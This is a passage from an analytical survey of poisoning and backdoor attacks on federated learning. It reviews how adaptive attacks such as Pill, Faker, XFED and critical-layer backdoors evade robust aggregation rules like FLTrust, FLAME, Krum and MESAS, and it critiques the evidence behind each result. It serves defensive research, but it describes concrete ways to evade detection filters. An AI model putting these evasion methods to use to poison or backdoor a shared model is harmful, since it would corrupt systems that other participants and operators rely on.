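The test is weaker evidence than it looks. On all six datasets, FLTrust's error rate was the same to two decimal places under the adaptive attack as under the attack the search started from. Either no attack could have raised the error rate further, or the search missed one that could. A miss is quite possible, since the search took only 100 random steps per malicious client and the network for the MNIST tests has about 140,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues say that stronger attacks may exist.

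The search did find damaging attacks when the root dataset was unrepresentative. With 60% of the root examples from one class, FLTrust's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 85% without an attack, 79% under the starting attack and 10% under the adaptive one. On the tissue images, the corresponding figures were 87%, 80% and 11%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 73% under the adaptive attack even when only 40% of the root examples came from one class. FLTrust therefore depends on representative root data even more against an attacker who knows the rule than against standard attacks.

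### Hiding the damage in a few parameters

Distance and cosine similarity add up contributions from all the parameters, although some affect the model's answers far more than others. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Poisoning with A Pill* by confining existing attacks to a small subnetwork, the "pill", with only one neuron or channel in most layers. The rest of the malicious update imitates an honest one, and a final adjustment brings the whole update's distance and similarity into the normal range.

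In their network for Fashion-MNIST, the pill has fewer than 300 of about 140,000 weights. If all coordinates of an honest update are equally large, an attacker can flip the signs of 280 of them and make them ten times as large, and the result still has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the honest update.

The attacker in this study pools the data of the compromised clients but does not know the aggregation rule. Guo and colleagues applied the method to sign flipping, the two Fang attacks and Min-Max. The table shows each rule's accuracy, in percent, on IID data under whichever of the four attacks lowered it most.

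| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Original attacks, 20% malicious | With pill, 20% malicious | With pill, 10% malicious | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, with pill, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 89.3 | 88.6 | 42.4 | 86.1 | 52 | 11 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.5 | 56.9 | 23.6 | 63.9 | 50 | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 87.7 | 81.7 | 42.2 | 63.8 | 45 | 20 |
| Bulyan | 89.5 | 67.0 | 57.8 | 83.9 | 54 | 23 |
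| Trimmed mean | 89.4 | 78.2 | 68.6 | 85.0 | 55 | 31 |
| FLAME | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 51 | 13 |
| DnC | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 56 | 46 |

FLTrust's result is the most striking because the original attacks hardly affected it. The accuracy it lost depended on the attack inside the pill. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy was 88.5% with sign flipping and 42.4% with the attack on the trimmed mean. The loss also depended on the proportion of malicious clients, and was only about four points when that was 10%.

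Multi-Krum did worst at 20%. The pill brings a malicious update's average distance to the others down to an honest client's level, and Multi-Krum selects updates by that distance alone. Hiding can also weaken the attack. Under the plain mean, which filters nothing, accuracy was 6% with the original sign-flipping attack and 33% with the pill added.

Guo and colleagues count DnC among the defences they bypassed, but it lost only 10 points on CIFAR-10, far less than any other rule. DnC looks for the direction in which the updates differ most, and a large change that several clients make to the same few parameters probably stands out in that direction. DnC requires the server to know *f*, and the attacker did not know that the server was using DnC. The CIFAR-10 models were also weak to begin with, at about 50% accuracy, while FLTrust reached 82% on the same dataset in Cao and colleagues' tests.

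### Faker

Wang and colleagues' attack, Faker, exploits the fact that different updates can get the same score. A malicious client trains a model honestly, then multiplies its parameters by positive factors. It chooses the factors to change the parameters as much as possible while keeping the similarity acceptable to the rule. The client has to know the rule but doesn't need any other client's update. Across seven datasets and eight defences, Wang and colleagues report that Faker does 1.1 to 9.0 times as much damage to accuracy as earlier attacks, even with a single malicious client.

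With 20 of 100 clients malicious and images from five classes on each client, Faker reduced accuracy on MNIST from 91% to 10% under FLTrust, from 90% to 57% under FLAME and from 52% to 34% under Krum. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy from 45% to 15% under FLTrust and from 42% to 10% under FLAME. A version of Faker for sybils reduced accuracy on MNIST from 90% to 37% under FoolsGold.

How much damage a single malicious client does depends on the size of the federation. When one client in 100 was malicious, FLTrust lost one point of accuracy on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, while FLAME lost none on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. Only ShieldFL, a rule based on cosine similarity, collapsed. The severe damage from one attacker was seen in tests with five clients, where one client is 20% of the federation.

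The comparison with earlier attacks also overstates Faker's advantage. Wang and colleagues wrote their own versions of the Fang attack and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack for each rule. Their Fang attack lowered Krum's accuracy on IID MNIST from 86% to 84%, whereas Cao and colleagues' lowered it from 90% to 10% with the same numbers of clients and attackers. Cao and colleagues' attacker knew more, which may explain part of the gap, but Faker still looks stronger when compared with a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10, where the earlier attacks did work against FLTrust, they reduced accuracy to 17% to 18%, and Faker reduced it to 15%.

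A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues describe servers that score complete models, while FLTrust as published scores updates. Suppose a parameter of the global model is 1.00, honest clients raise it to 1.01 and a malicious client sends 0.90. The two model values are both positive, but the updates are +0.01 and −0.10, so FLTrust as published would reject the malicious one. Faker multiplies a model's parameters by positive factors, which always keeps its similarity to the original model positive, so it automatically passes FLTrust's test when the server scores complete models. The two earlier attacks also passed FLTrust in every round on six of the seven datasets, which suggests that the test was too easy.

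Krum, the median and the trimmed mean work the same on models as on updates. All clients start from the same global model, so the distance between two models equals the distance between their updates. The results for FLTrust, FLAME and FoolsGold may depend heavily on which is used.

In the version of norm clipping tested, the server discarded models whose length exceeded a limit or fell below four-fifths of it. The Faker attack reduced accuracy under this rule from 89% to 82% on MNIST and from 48% to 10% on CIFAR-10. These results provide little evidence about how a server that clips updates and averages them would perform.

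The results also vary in ways the paper does not explain. On MNIST, FLTrust kept 88% accuracy under Faker when each client had images from all ten classes, 10% with five classes and 66% with two. With a Dirichlet partition and a different network, it kept 93%. Faker's 100% success rate means only that the rule accepted the malicious models, which can happen without much loss of accuracy.

### Scoring a random subset of parameters

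As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that the server compute the similarity on a random subset of the parameters, chosen after all clients have submitted their models. The attacker then cannot balance its changes over exactly the parameters the server compares. With about half of the parameters in the subset and 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's accuracy under Faker rose from 10% to 90% on MNIST and from 15% to 45% on CIFAR-10, practically its level without an attack. FLAME also recovered. Krum returned to 50% on MNIST, close to its poor result without an attack.

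The reason this works so well is unclear. If a harmful change is spread over many parameters, a random half of them contains about half of the change and half of everything else, so the cosine similarity should be nearly the same. It should differ mainly when a few parameters dominate the comparison. The remedy may therefore work against the particular way Faker balances its factors, but not against high-dimensional attacks in general.

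Wang and colleagues did not test the remedy against an attacker who had adapted to it, for example by spreading the changes evenly or staying further inside the accepted range. They argue that an attacker who alters a random subset of parameters will rarely pick the same ones as the server, but this covers only one possible response.

### Attackers who neither know the rule nor coordinate

The attacks so far assume that malicious clients know the rule, see honest updates or share information with one another. *XFED* (2026) removes all three assumptions. Its scenario is malware on many devices, each with only its own data and the global models the server has sent it. The devices share a goal because they run the same program, but they never communicate.

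Such a device cannot measure how much honest updates differ. It uses the distance the global model moved in earlier rounds to estimate the permitted deviation, because honest updates that vary widely tend to produce larger moves. It then shifts its own honest update by that amount in a harmful direction. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 20% malicious clients. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the server sampled 500 of 50,000 clients per round.

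| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | EMNIST, sampled clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.4 | 55.3 | 76.5 | 60.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 4.7 | 53.6 | 10.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 19.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.9 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

FLAME's failure is surprising, because the data in these four tests were IID, which should make clustering easy. The formulas in *XFED* may explain it. In them, each client sends its complete model, and the stronger version of the attack moves that model towards zero. Shrinking a model doesn't change its angle with any other model, and FLAME's published algorithm clusters complete models by angle, so it could not detect the change. If the code follows the published formulas for both the attack and FLAME,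 a version of FLAME that compares updates might do much better.

Knowing the rule still helped the attacker against some targets. On MNIST, the Fang attack lowered accuracy by 21 points under the trimmed mean and 14 under the median, somewhat more than the independent attackers did. FoolsGold's results varied widely with both the number of attackers and the dataset. On MNIST, 5% malicious clients were enough to break both FoolsGold and FLAME.

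FLTrust was the exception, losing at most 9 points of accuracy to the independent attackers and 12 to any other attack in the study across eight combinations of dataset and network. However, none of these attacks was designed against FLTrust. *XFED* recommends FLTrust where the operator can collect root data, and otherwise Multi-Krum when fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. The Multi-Krum recommendation is hard to reconcile with the pill attack, which reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 64% with only 10% malicious clients.

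### Keeping the attacker guessing

If knowing the rule helps an attacker, a server could switch between rules. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) propose a server that chooses among the available rules during training. They argue that every existing rule has some attack that defeats it, and that real attackers can use more than one method. Some malicious clients might send decoys to protect the others, or the whole group might change its attack between rounds.

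Yue and colleagues also designed Trapsetter, an attack against this stronger defence. It steers the global model to a point close to where honest training would have taken it, but where the model performs badly. They report that it did 5% to 15% more damage than other leading attacks. The pill attack and the independent attackers in *XFED* did not need to know the rule, so keeping it secret is weak protection.

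Client momentum helps centred clipping resist small repeated errors, but one attack targets momentum itself. In relocated orthogonal perturbation, as Yue and colleagues describe it, malicious clients follow the average momentum and add a component at right angles to it. They don't openly oppose the honest direction, but the sideways error can build up over many rounds.

The last table compares the rules on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. Each cell gives percentage accuracy without and with the attack, and a dash means the study did not test the rule. The networks and data splits differ between studies, so the figures can be compared only within a column. The pill column shows the worst of the four attacks. Wang and colleagues' norm clipping is the version that discards models. None of the four studies tested CONTRA or centred clipping.

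| Rule | Cao and colleagues: attacker knows the rule and all updates | Wang and colleagues: attacker knows the rule and one client's model | Guo and colleagues: attacker does not know the rule but pools compromised clients' data | *XFED*: attacker knows neither the rule nor other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 46 → 10 | 36 → 24 | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | – | – | 50 → 8 | 82 → 60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75 → 25 | – | 45 → 20 | 82 → 56 |
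| Trimmed mean | 76 → 28 | – | 55 → 31 | 80 → 29 |
| Bulyan | – | – | 54 → 23 | – |
| DnC | – | – | 56 → 46 | – |
| Norm clipping | – | 48 → 10 | – | – |
| FoolsGold | – | 48 → 10 | – | 85 → 32 |
| FLAME | – | 42 → 10 | 51 → 13 | 84 → 17 |
| FLTrust | 82 → 80 | 45 → 15 | 52 → 11 | 80 → 71 |

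## Do the rules still stop backdoors when the attacker knows them?

Unlike an attack on overall accuracy, a backdoor attack does not have to push the model away from what it learns from honest clients. An operator would not deploy a model that did its ordinary task badly, so the attacker trains mostly on correct data, which makes much of the poisoned update the same as an honest one.

Suppose an honest update has length 1 and the attacker adds a backdoor component of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The resulting update has length 1.12 and a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the honest update, so it could easily pass for an honest one. If 20% of clients send this component, it shifts the mean by only 0.1 per round. But honest clients do little to correct a backdoor, so after ten rounds the total shift could be as long as an honest update.

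Nguyen and colleagues point out that a malicious client controls both the direction and the length of what it sends, so no filter can guarantee to find every poisoned update. The usual way to exploit this is to penalise detectable differences during training. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, write the malicious client's objective as

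*α* · (loss on ordinary and triggered data) + (1 − *α*) · (difference from honest updates, as the server measures it).

A smaller *α* makes the update harder to detect but limits how effective the backdoor can be. A good defence prevents the attacker from inserting a backdoor that is both effective and undetected.

### Norm clipping and rare inputs

Clipping stopped the backdoor in the 2019 test by Sun and colleagues, but that backdoor was hard to plant. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the handwritten 7s that the attacker wanted misread, which would undo some of the damage. The backdoor became harder to plant as the number of people whose 7s were targeted rose from 10 to 50, and it worked less well when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Sun and colleagues expected better attacks, and suggested that an attacker might plan over several rounds or search directly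 for the most damaging update within the clipping bound.

*Attack of the Tails* showed in 2020 that edge-case backdoors, which are triggered by rare inputs, could get past clipping. Honest clients hold few of these inputs, so their updates do little to correct the backdoor. The attacker therefore doesn't need long updates, and limiting their length does little to weaken the attack.

Later tests support the reply. Dao and colleagues tested an edge-case attack on handwritten characters in which the attacker did not know which rule the server used. The success rate was still 93.8% with norm clipping, compared with 91.6% without any defence. After the attack stopped, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 184 rounds with clipping and 198 without it.

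Clipping does better against some other backdoors. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* repeated Sun and colleagues' set-up on CIFAR-10, where a clipping bound of 10 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% without affecting ordinary accuracy. Adding weak noise reduced it to 14%. On tweets, the same combination left the success rate at about 35%.

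An attacker who knows the clipping bound can scale each malicious update to exactly that length. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker the rule, its settings and every honest update before the malicious clients had to send theirs. With one malicious client among 20 scaling its updates this way, the backdoor succeeded 90.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the model kept 88% accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers report that a single malicious client succeeded at every bound loose enough to leave the model usable.

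Adding noise does not reliably stop backdoors either. With nine malicious clients out of 20, Krauß and Dmitrienko measured a backdoor success rate of 42.8% under clipping, almost the same as with no defence. Adding noise to the clipping raised that rate to 60.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 64% to 51%. Sun and colleagues' result therefore depends on the backdoor, the task and the amount of noise.

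### FLAME's own adaptive tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against three ways of evading its clustering, using network traffic from household devices. In the first, 40 of 100 clients tried to plant up to eight backdoors at once. In the second, malicious clients poisoned between 5% and 20% of their data, in varying shares, so that their models filled the gap between the honest group and the heavily poisoned models. In the third, malicious clients added noise to their models. FLAME kept the backdoor success rate at 0% in all three tests.

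The second test is the most informative because clustering failed completely. Clustering alone left the backdoor with a 100% success rate. When FLAME also used clipping and noise, only 5.7% of the models it rejected were malicious, as were two-thirds of those it accepted. With 80 malicious clients among 200, these rates imply that it discarded about 83 honest models and 5 malicious ones, so clipping and noise must have stopped the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a poisoned model close to the honest ones has less effect, so a little noise can cancel that effect.

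In another test on the same data, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a level that cut ordinary accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. This task is easier than image recognition, so it tolerates more noise.

### A later attack on FLAME

In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested FLAME against an untargeted attack based on earlier work, which failed completely, and their own backdoor attack, which succeeded. A likely reason is that FLAME accepts only small deviations, which honest clients can correct when the attacker is trying to lower accuracy but not when the attacker is trying to plant a backdoor.

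Their attacker turns each poisoned update towards the average honest update until its angle to every honest update is no larger than the widest angle between any two honest updates. The attacker also keeps the update's length within FLAME's limit. Attackers who do not know the rule use Euclidean distance instead of angle, and those who cannot see honest updates estimate them from the malicious clients' clean data. The table shows backdoor success rates in per cent, with a distributed backdoor attack (DBA) for comparison.

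| Dataset | Malicious clients | DBA | Attacker knows the rule and honest updates | Attacker knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2% | 2 | 61 | 43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 19 | 96 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 3 | 65 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 27 | 79 | 63 |
| FEMNIST | 2% | 20 | 64 | 51 |
| FEMNIST | 20% | 43 | 93 | 86 |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within about three percentage points of its level without an attack. Knowing the rule and the honest updates helped the attacker, but an attacker who knew neither still did far better than DBA. Part of that lead may come from the trigger, since DBA splits its trigger between clients and the new attack uses a whole one. A fairer comparison would be with an attack that uses an ordinary whole trigger and isn't designed to evade FLAME.

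A more serious doubt is whether Yang and colleagues tested the full FLAME defence. They describe it as clipping, clustering and averaging, and leave out the noise that the published rule adds afterwards. That noise is one of the steps meant to protect the model when clustering fails. In Nguyen and colleagues' second test, clustering failed and the later steps saved the model. If Yang and colleagues' code matches their description, the attack defeated FLAME without the noise step.

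The same approach worked against defences that use a client's past behaviour. One of them, MDAM, has clients send momentum and averages the most tightly packed group of *n* − *f* clients. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, the tailored attack succeeded 76% of the time without momentum, 67% with the momentum setting *β* at 0.9 and 59% with *β* at 0.99. Momentum helped, but much less than it helps centred clipping against small repeated errors. Against FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction from earlier rounds, the backdoor succeeded 25% of the time with 5% malicious clients and 84% with 20%, although the attack was not designed for FLDetector.

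### Backdoors confined to a few layers

A neural network processes its input in successive layers, and a backdoor may need only a few of them. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* shows this by swapping layers between a clean five-layer network and a backdoored copy. Replacing one layer of the backdoored network with its clean version disabled the backdoor. Putting only the backdoored version of that layer into the clean network made the backdoor work there.

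A malicious client can therefore poison only the critical layers and fill the rest of its model with an average of honest ones. It tests the result against a simulated filter and poisons fewer layers if the filter rejects it. In the tests, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server sampled 10 clients per round. The table gives average success rates in per cent on non-IID data, for an ordinary backdoor and for one confined to critical layers. VGG19 is a large image-recognition network.

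| Rule | VGG19 on CIFAR-10, ordinary | VGG19 on CIFAR-10, confined | Small network on Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Small network on Fashion-MNIST, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 74.7 | 83.6 | 99.9 | 78.8 |
| FLTrust | 67.3 | 65.4 | 69.0 | 77.1 |
| FLAME | 7.8 | 60.7 | 0.1 | 74.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.8 | 75.9 | 0.4 | 74.9 |

FLAME and Multi-Krum stopped the ordinary backdoor but not the confined one. FLTrust stopped neither, so confining the backdoor helped the attacker little against FLTrust. With ResNet-18, FLAME accepted 93% of the malicious models and only 59% of the honest ones. Averaging made the malicious models more typical than honest models trained on one client's unusual data.

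A control experiment shows that FLAME's acceptance rate is a poor measure of an attack's harm. When malicious clients poisoned non-critical layers instead of the same number of critical ones, FLAME accepted 98.5% of their models, nearly the same rate as for the critical-layer attack. On VGG19, the backdoor succeeded only 3% of the time when non-critical layers were poisoned, compared with 84% for critical layers.

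An attacker can also make the backdoor easier for the model to learn. *FTA* trains a generator to add a faint trigger to each image, so that the network represents the image much like a real one from the target class. The model can then reuse connections it already has, so the update contains fewer unusual changes. The paper reports attack success rates above 98% against eight defences, without the attacker knowing the aggregation rule.

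### Matching several measures at once

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested whether an attacker could satisfy several measures at once by adding a penalty for each one to the malicious client's objective. They rescaled the penalties so that measures with small values would still count. Their attacker could also copy selected layers from an honestly trained model.

In the main tests, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds without attackers before nine of the 20 clients began attacking. All clients had IID data. The table shows the backdoor's success rate after aggregation, in per cent.

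| Rule | No adaptation | More poisoned data, honest last layer | Distance matched to honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.9 | 63.5 | 83.7 |
| FoolsGold | 1.9 | 63.5 | 1.9 |
| Krum | 83.5 | 93.1 | 89.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 88.8 | 84.5 |
| FLTrust | 23.1 | 45.5 | 74.7 |
| MESAS | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

FoolsGold is the clearest case of a rule that works until the attacker adapts to it. In deep networks, it compares only the last layer of the clients' models. When malicious clients copied that layer from an honest model, the backdoor succeeded exactly as often as it would have with no defence. Comparing every layer would remove this weakness, but the malicious clients could then try to disguise the other layers too.

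CONTRA also looks for clients that resemble one another, but Krauß and Dmitrienko did not test it, nor did Fenaux and colleagues or Yang and colleagues. The last-layer attack would apply directly only to a version of CONTRA that compared the last layer alone.

Krum and FLAME did worse than no defence even before the attacker adapted, because they favoured the malicious updates. However, without a defence, matching the distance left the model with 49% ordinary accuracy, compared with 64% when only honest clients contributed, and an operator might notice the drop.

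FLTrust's results varied more than the table shows. When each client's data leaned towards one class, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 64% to 8%, but when the class mix differed at random between clients, the rate was 82%, slightly above the 77% without a defence. Krauß and Dmitrienko also say that FLTrust's small trust scores slow training. The published rule divides by the sum of the scores, so small scores alone should not slow training, and the version they tested may differ from the original.

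### MESAS

Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence, MESAS, makes the attacker match six measures. These are each client's Euclidean and cosine distance from the current global model, the number of parameters that increased, the variance of the parameters, and the largest and smallest parameter changes. MESAS computes them for the whole model and for each layer.

For each measure, the server uses statistical tests to check whether the clients' values lie evenly around the median. If they don't, it splits the clients into two groups and discards the smaller one, repeating this until the remaining values pass the tests. This avoids removing a fixed share of clients when nobody is attacking, but it still requires an honest majority and a suitable significance level for the tests.

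Matching one measure is meant to make others harder to match. For example, scaling an update to a normal length may change its angle, and hiding a change in variance may require a few extreme parameters. Krauß and Dmitrienko's attacker managed to match both distances and the largest and smallest changes, but its updates then stood out in the variance and the count. In a few runs it also matched the variance, which greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, but it never matched the count in addition to the others.

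The count is hard to optimize with ordinary training because it changes only in whole steps. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the count the same, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the parameter. This blocks gradient-based search but does not prove that no suitable update exists. Fenaux and colleagues propose replacing such a measure with a smooth approximation during training. They expect this to defeat MESAS, but they did not test it because the code was not public.

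### Do more measures close the gap?

Tests by Fenaux and colleagues suggest that extra measures mainly increase the number of malicious clients an attacker needs. The tests include Multi-Metrics, a rule that combines two kinds of distance with cosine similarity and averages the updates from the 30% of clients with the best scores. The table shows how many malicious clients out of 20 were needed for a success rate above 50%. The last column shows the results when the server also fine-tunes the aggregated model on clean data. The study tested up to eight malicious clients, and a dash marks a combination it did not report.

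| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | MNIST | CIFAR-10, IID, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | – | – | 4 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 | 1 | More than 8 |
| FLAME | 2 | 4 | 8 | More than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 2 | 4 | More than 8 |

On IID CIFAR-10, backdooring Multi-Metrics took four times as many malicious clients as backdooring Krum. On the other two datasets, it took fewer than backdooring FLAME, so the benefit of combining measures varied. Multi-Metrics keeps only six of 20 clients, so four malicious ones, if all selected, can supply two-thirds of the average. It also weights clients by the amount of data they claim to have, which a selected attacker can exaggerate.

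MESAS checks far more numbers, but six measures per layer still total only a few hundred in a network with about eleven million parameters. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can satisfy all these checks and still insert a working backdoor without ruining ordinary accuracy. In these studies, only the designers of MESAS tested attacks against it.

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on clean data, doesn't depend on recognising malicious updates. Fenaux and colleagues reason that filters stop large deviations and fine-tuning removes small ones, so if the two ranges overlap, the attacker has no deviation left to use. Neither defence was enough alone, and one malicious client defeated fine-tuning by planting the backdoor with much larger updates.

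Fine-tuning combined with Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics withstood eight malicious clients on all three datasets, but two malicious clients still defeated fine-tuning combined with a median-based rule. The successful combinations left some of the backdoor in place. On IID CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 14% of the time with FLAME, 27% with Krum and 36% with Multi-Metrics, and ordinary accuracy was 75% to 80%. Fine-tuning also required the server to have its own clean data, 2,000 images in these tests, which removes one advantage these rules have over FLTrust.

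The theory behind combining a filter with fine-tuning describes an attack only by its expected distance from the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that the best attack on the filter must also be the best attack on the combination, because it gets the largest deviation past the filter. But the experiments with critical layers show that similar-looking updates can have very different effects, and two updates at the same distance may also differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. An attacker who optimised updates both to pass the filter and to survive fine-tuning would be a harder test than the attacks on the filters alone.

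## Can the server tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data?

A server can often tell malicious clients from honest ones when the honest clients have similar data and the attackers do not try to imitate them. This becomes much harder when honest clients' data differ. In some cases no method could tell them apart, because the same set of updates could have been produced with different clients being the malicious ones.

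A detection method's false-positive rate is the share of honest clients it flags as malicious, and its false-negative rate is the share of malicious clients it misses.

### When honest clients have similar data

*LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) measured how often a malicious update got past Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. The federation had 100 clients with IID data, 25 of them malicious. The server drew ten clients per round, or 12 for Bulyan, and knew that exactly two of them were malicious. The attackers either planted a trigger of one or nine pixels or changed the labels of one or four classes.

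The table covers the last 10 of 100 rounds for three combinations of dataset and network, each repeated three times, which gives 90 rounds per attack. The last column follows from the number of updates each rule keeps.

| Rule | Updates kept | Rounds with a malicious update, 1-pixel | 9-pixel | Either label attack | Honest clients discarded if no malicious update gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
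| Krum | 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 7 of 8 |
| Multi-Krum | 3 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 8 |
| Bulyan | 6 of 12 | 24 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 4 of 10 |

If each rule had chosen the same number of updates at random, Krum would have let in a malicious one about 18 times in 90, Multi-Krum 48 times and Bulyan 70 times. All three did much better than that. Bulyan's 24 failures probably came mostly from one network on CIFAR-10, where the one-pixel backdoor succeeded 53% of the time. On the other two networks the backdoor succeeded about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

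Krum discarded every malicious client, but it also discarded seven of the eight honest ones in every round, so its perfect record does not mean that it identified the malicious clients. If the server treated every discarded client as a suspect, its false-positive rate would be 87.5%. Discarding so many honest clients also made the model less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 network where Bulyan failed, ordinary accuracy under the one-pixel attack was 71.4% with Krum, 77.4% with Multi-Krum and 82.0% with plain averaging.

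The updates contained enough information to identify the attackers. In a separate test with the nine-pixel trigger, Krum's score ranked a random malicious client as more unusual than a random honest one at least 99% of the time. A server that removed only the two most unusual clients would rarely have removed an honest one. However, these attackers did not try to evade the rule, and all repeats used the same random seed, so the 90 rounds are weaker evidence than 90 independent rounds.

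Tijani and colleagues also prove a condition under which Krum never selects a malicious update. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest updates, and suppose that every malicious update is at least (1 + *γ*)Δ away from every honest one. Krum then selects an honest update if

(1 + *γ*)² > (*n* − *f* − 2)/(*n* − 2*f* − 1).

If two of ten clients are malicious, *γ* must be above about 0.10. The Min-Max attack keeps its updates within Δ of every honest update, so the condition never holds against it. Non-IID data increases Δ, which lets an attacker deviate further before the guarantee applies.

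Tijani and colleagues propose LiBRA, which compares the outputs of the clients' models instead of their parameters. Each client adjusts random images until its own model assigns them strongly to each class. It then sends the server its model's average outputs, which for ten classes form a table of 100 numbers. Krum worked as well with these tables as with full updates. But each client computes its own table, so a malicious client could send a false one, and Tijani and colleagues did not test this.

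### Comparing a client with its own past

An honest client with unusual data may send updates that differ from everyone else's but are consistent from round to round. FLDetector, which assigns suspicion scores, tries to use this consistency. It predicts each client's next update from the previous one:

predicted update = previous update + *Ĥ*·(change in the global model),

where *Ĥ* estimates how gradients change as the model moves. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, averaged over recent rounds. If the scores fall into separate groups, the server removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

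Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector after slightly altering the images or labels to make the tasks harder. It made no errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, it flagged no clients, giving a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of 100%. They explain that honest updates on FEMNIST lie farther apart, which leaves more room for malicious ones among them. That is plausible, but the FEMNIST test also had three times as many clients and about six times as many classes, so differences between clients may not be the only cause.

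They then designed an adaptive attack in which a malicious client calculates the update the server predicts for it and adds a harmful deviation. The deviation's length is the average gap between clients' predicted and actual updates. The table shows FLDetector's error rates with 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset | FedSGD, honest clients flagged | FedSGD, malicious clients missed | FedAvg, honest clients flagged | FedAvg, malicious clients missed |
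|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At these rates, on MNIST with FedSGD, the server would remove 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. The malicious share would rise from 20% to 31%, so using the detector would be worse than doing nothing. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and malicious share (5% to 20%). It caught every malicious client in only two of them, and in those it also flagged 21% and 37% of the honest clients.

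Detection errors also undermine later repairs. FedRecover, which rebuilds a model after an attack, needs a list of the clients to exclude. On FEMNIST, when the list omitted 30% of the malicious clients and included 30% of the honest ones, the repaired model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) finds that FLDetector is inaccurate in many cases and attributes this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that detection methods often flag honest clients, especially when attackers combine targeted and untargeted attacks.

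The server may identify malicious clients more reliably if it waits for evidence of harm. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* proposes FLForensics, which starts from an input that the trained model got wrong and looks for the clients responsible. It identified them almost perfectly, with no false positives on CIFAR-10. A version that relied on that input alone wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest clients as malicious. This can help an operator remove attackers, but only after the model has learned the backdoor.

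### Why no rule can always tell

Suppose four clients send 0, one sends 5, and the server knows that one of the five is malicious. If the client that sent 5 is malicious, the honest mean is 0. If that client is honest but has unusual data, one of the others is malicious and the honest mean is 1.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which case is true.

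This example also explains the limit on robustness given earlier, *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). If the four clients that sent 0 are honest, they agree exactly, so a robust rule must output 0. If the client that sent 5 is honest and one of the others is malicious, the honest updates are 0, 0, 0 and 5. Their mean is 1.25, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 1.25² = 1.56. Their variance is 4.69. The squared error is 1/3 of the variance, which equals *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for five clients with one malicious.

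Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extended the argument from one round to the finished model. If *g* is the mean of the honest clients' gradients, they assume that the average squared distance of those gradients from *g* is at most

*G*² + *B*²‖*g*‖².

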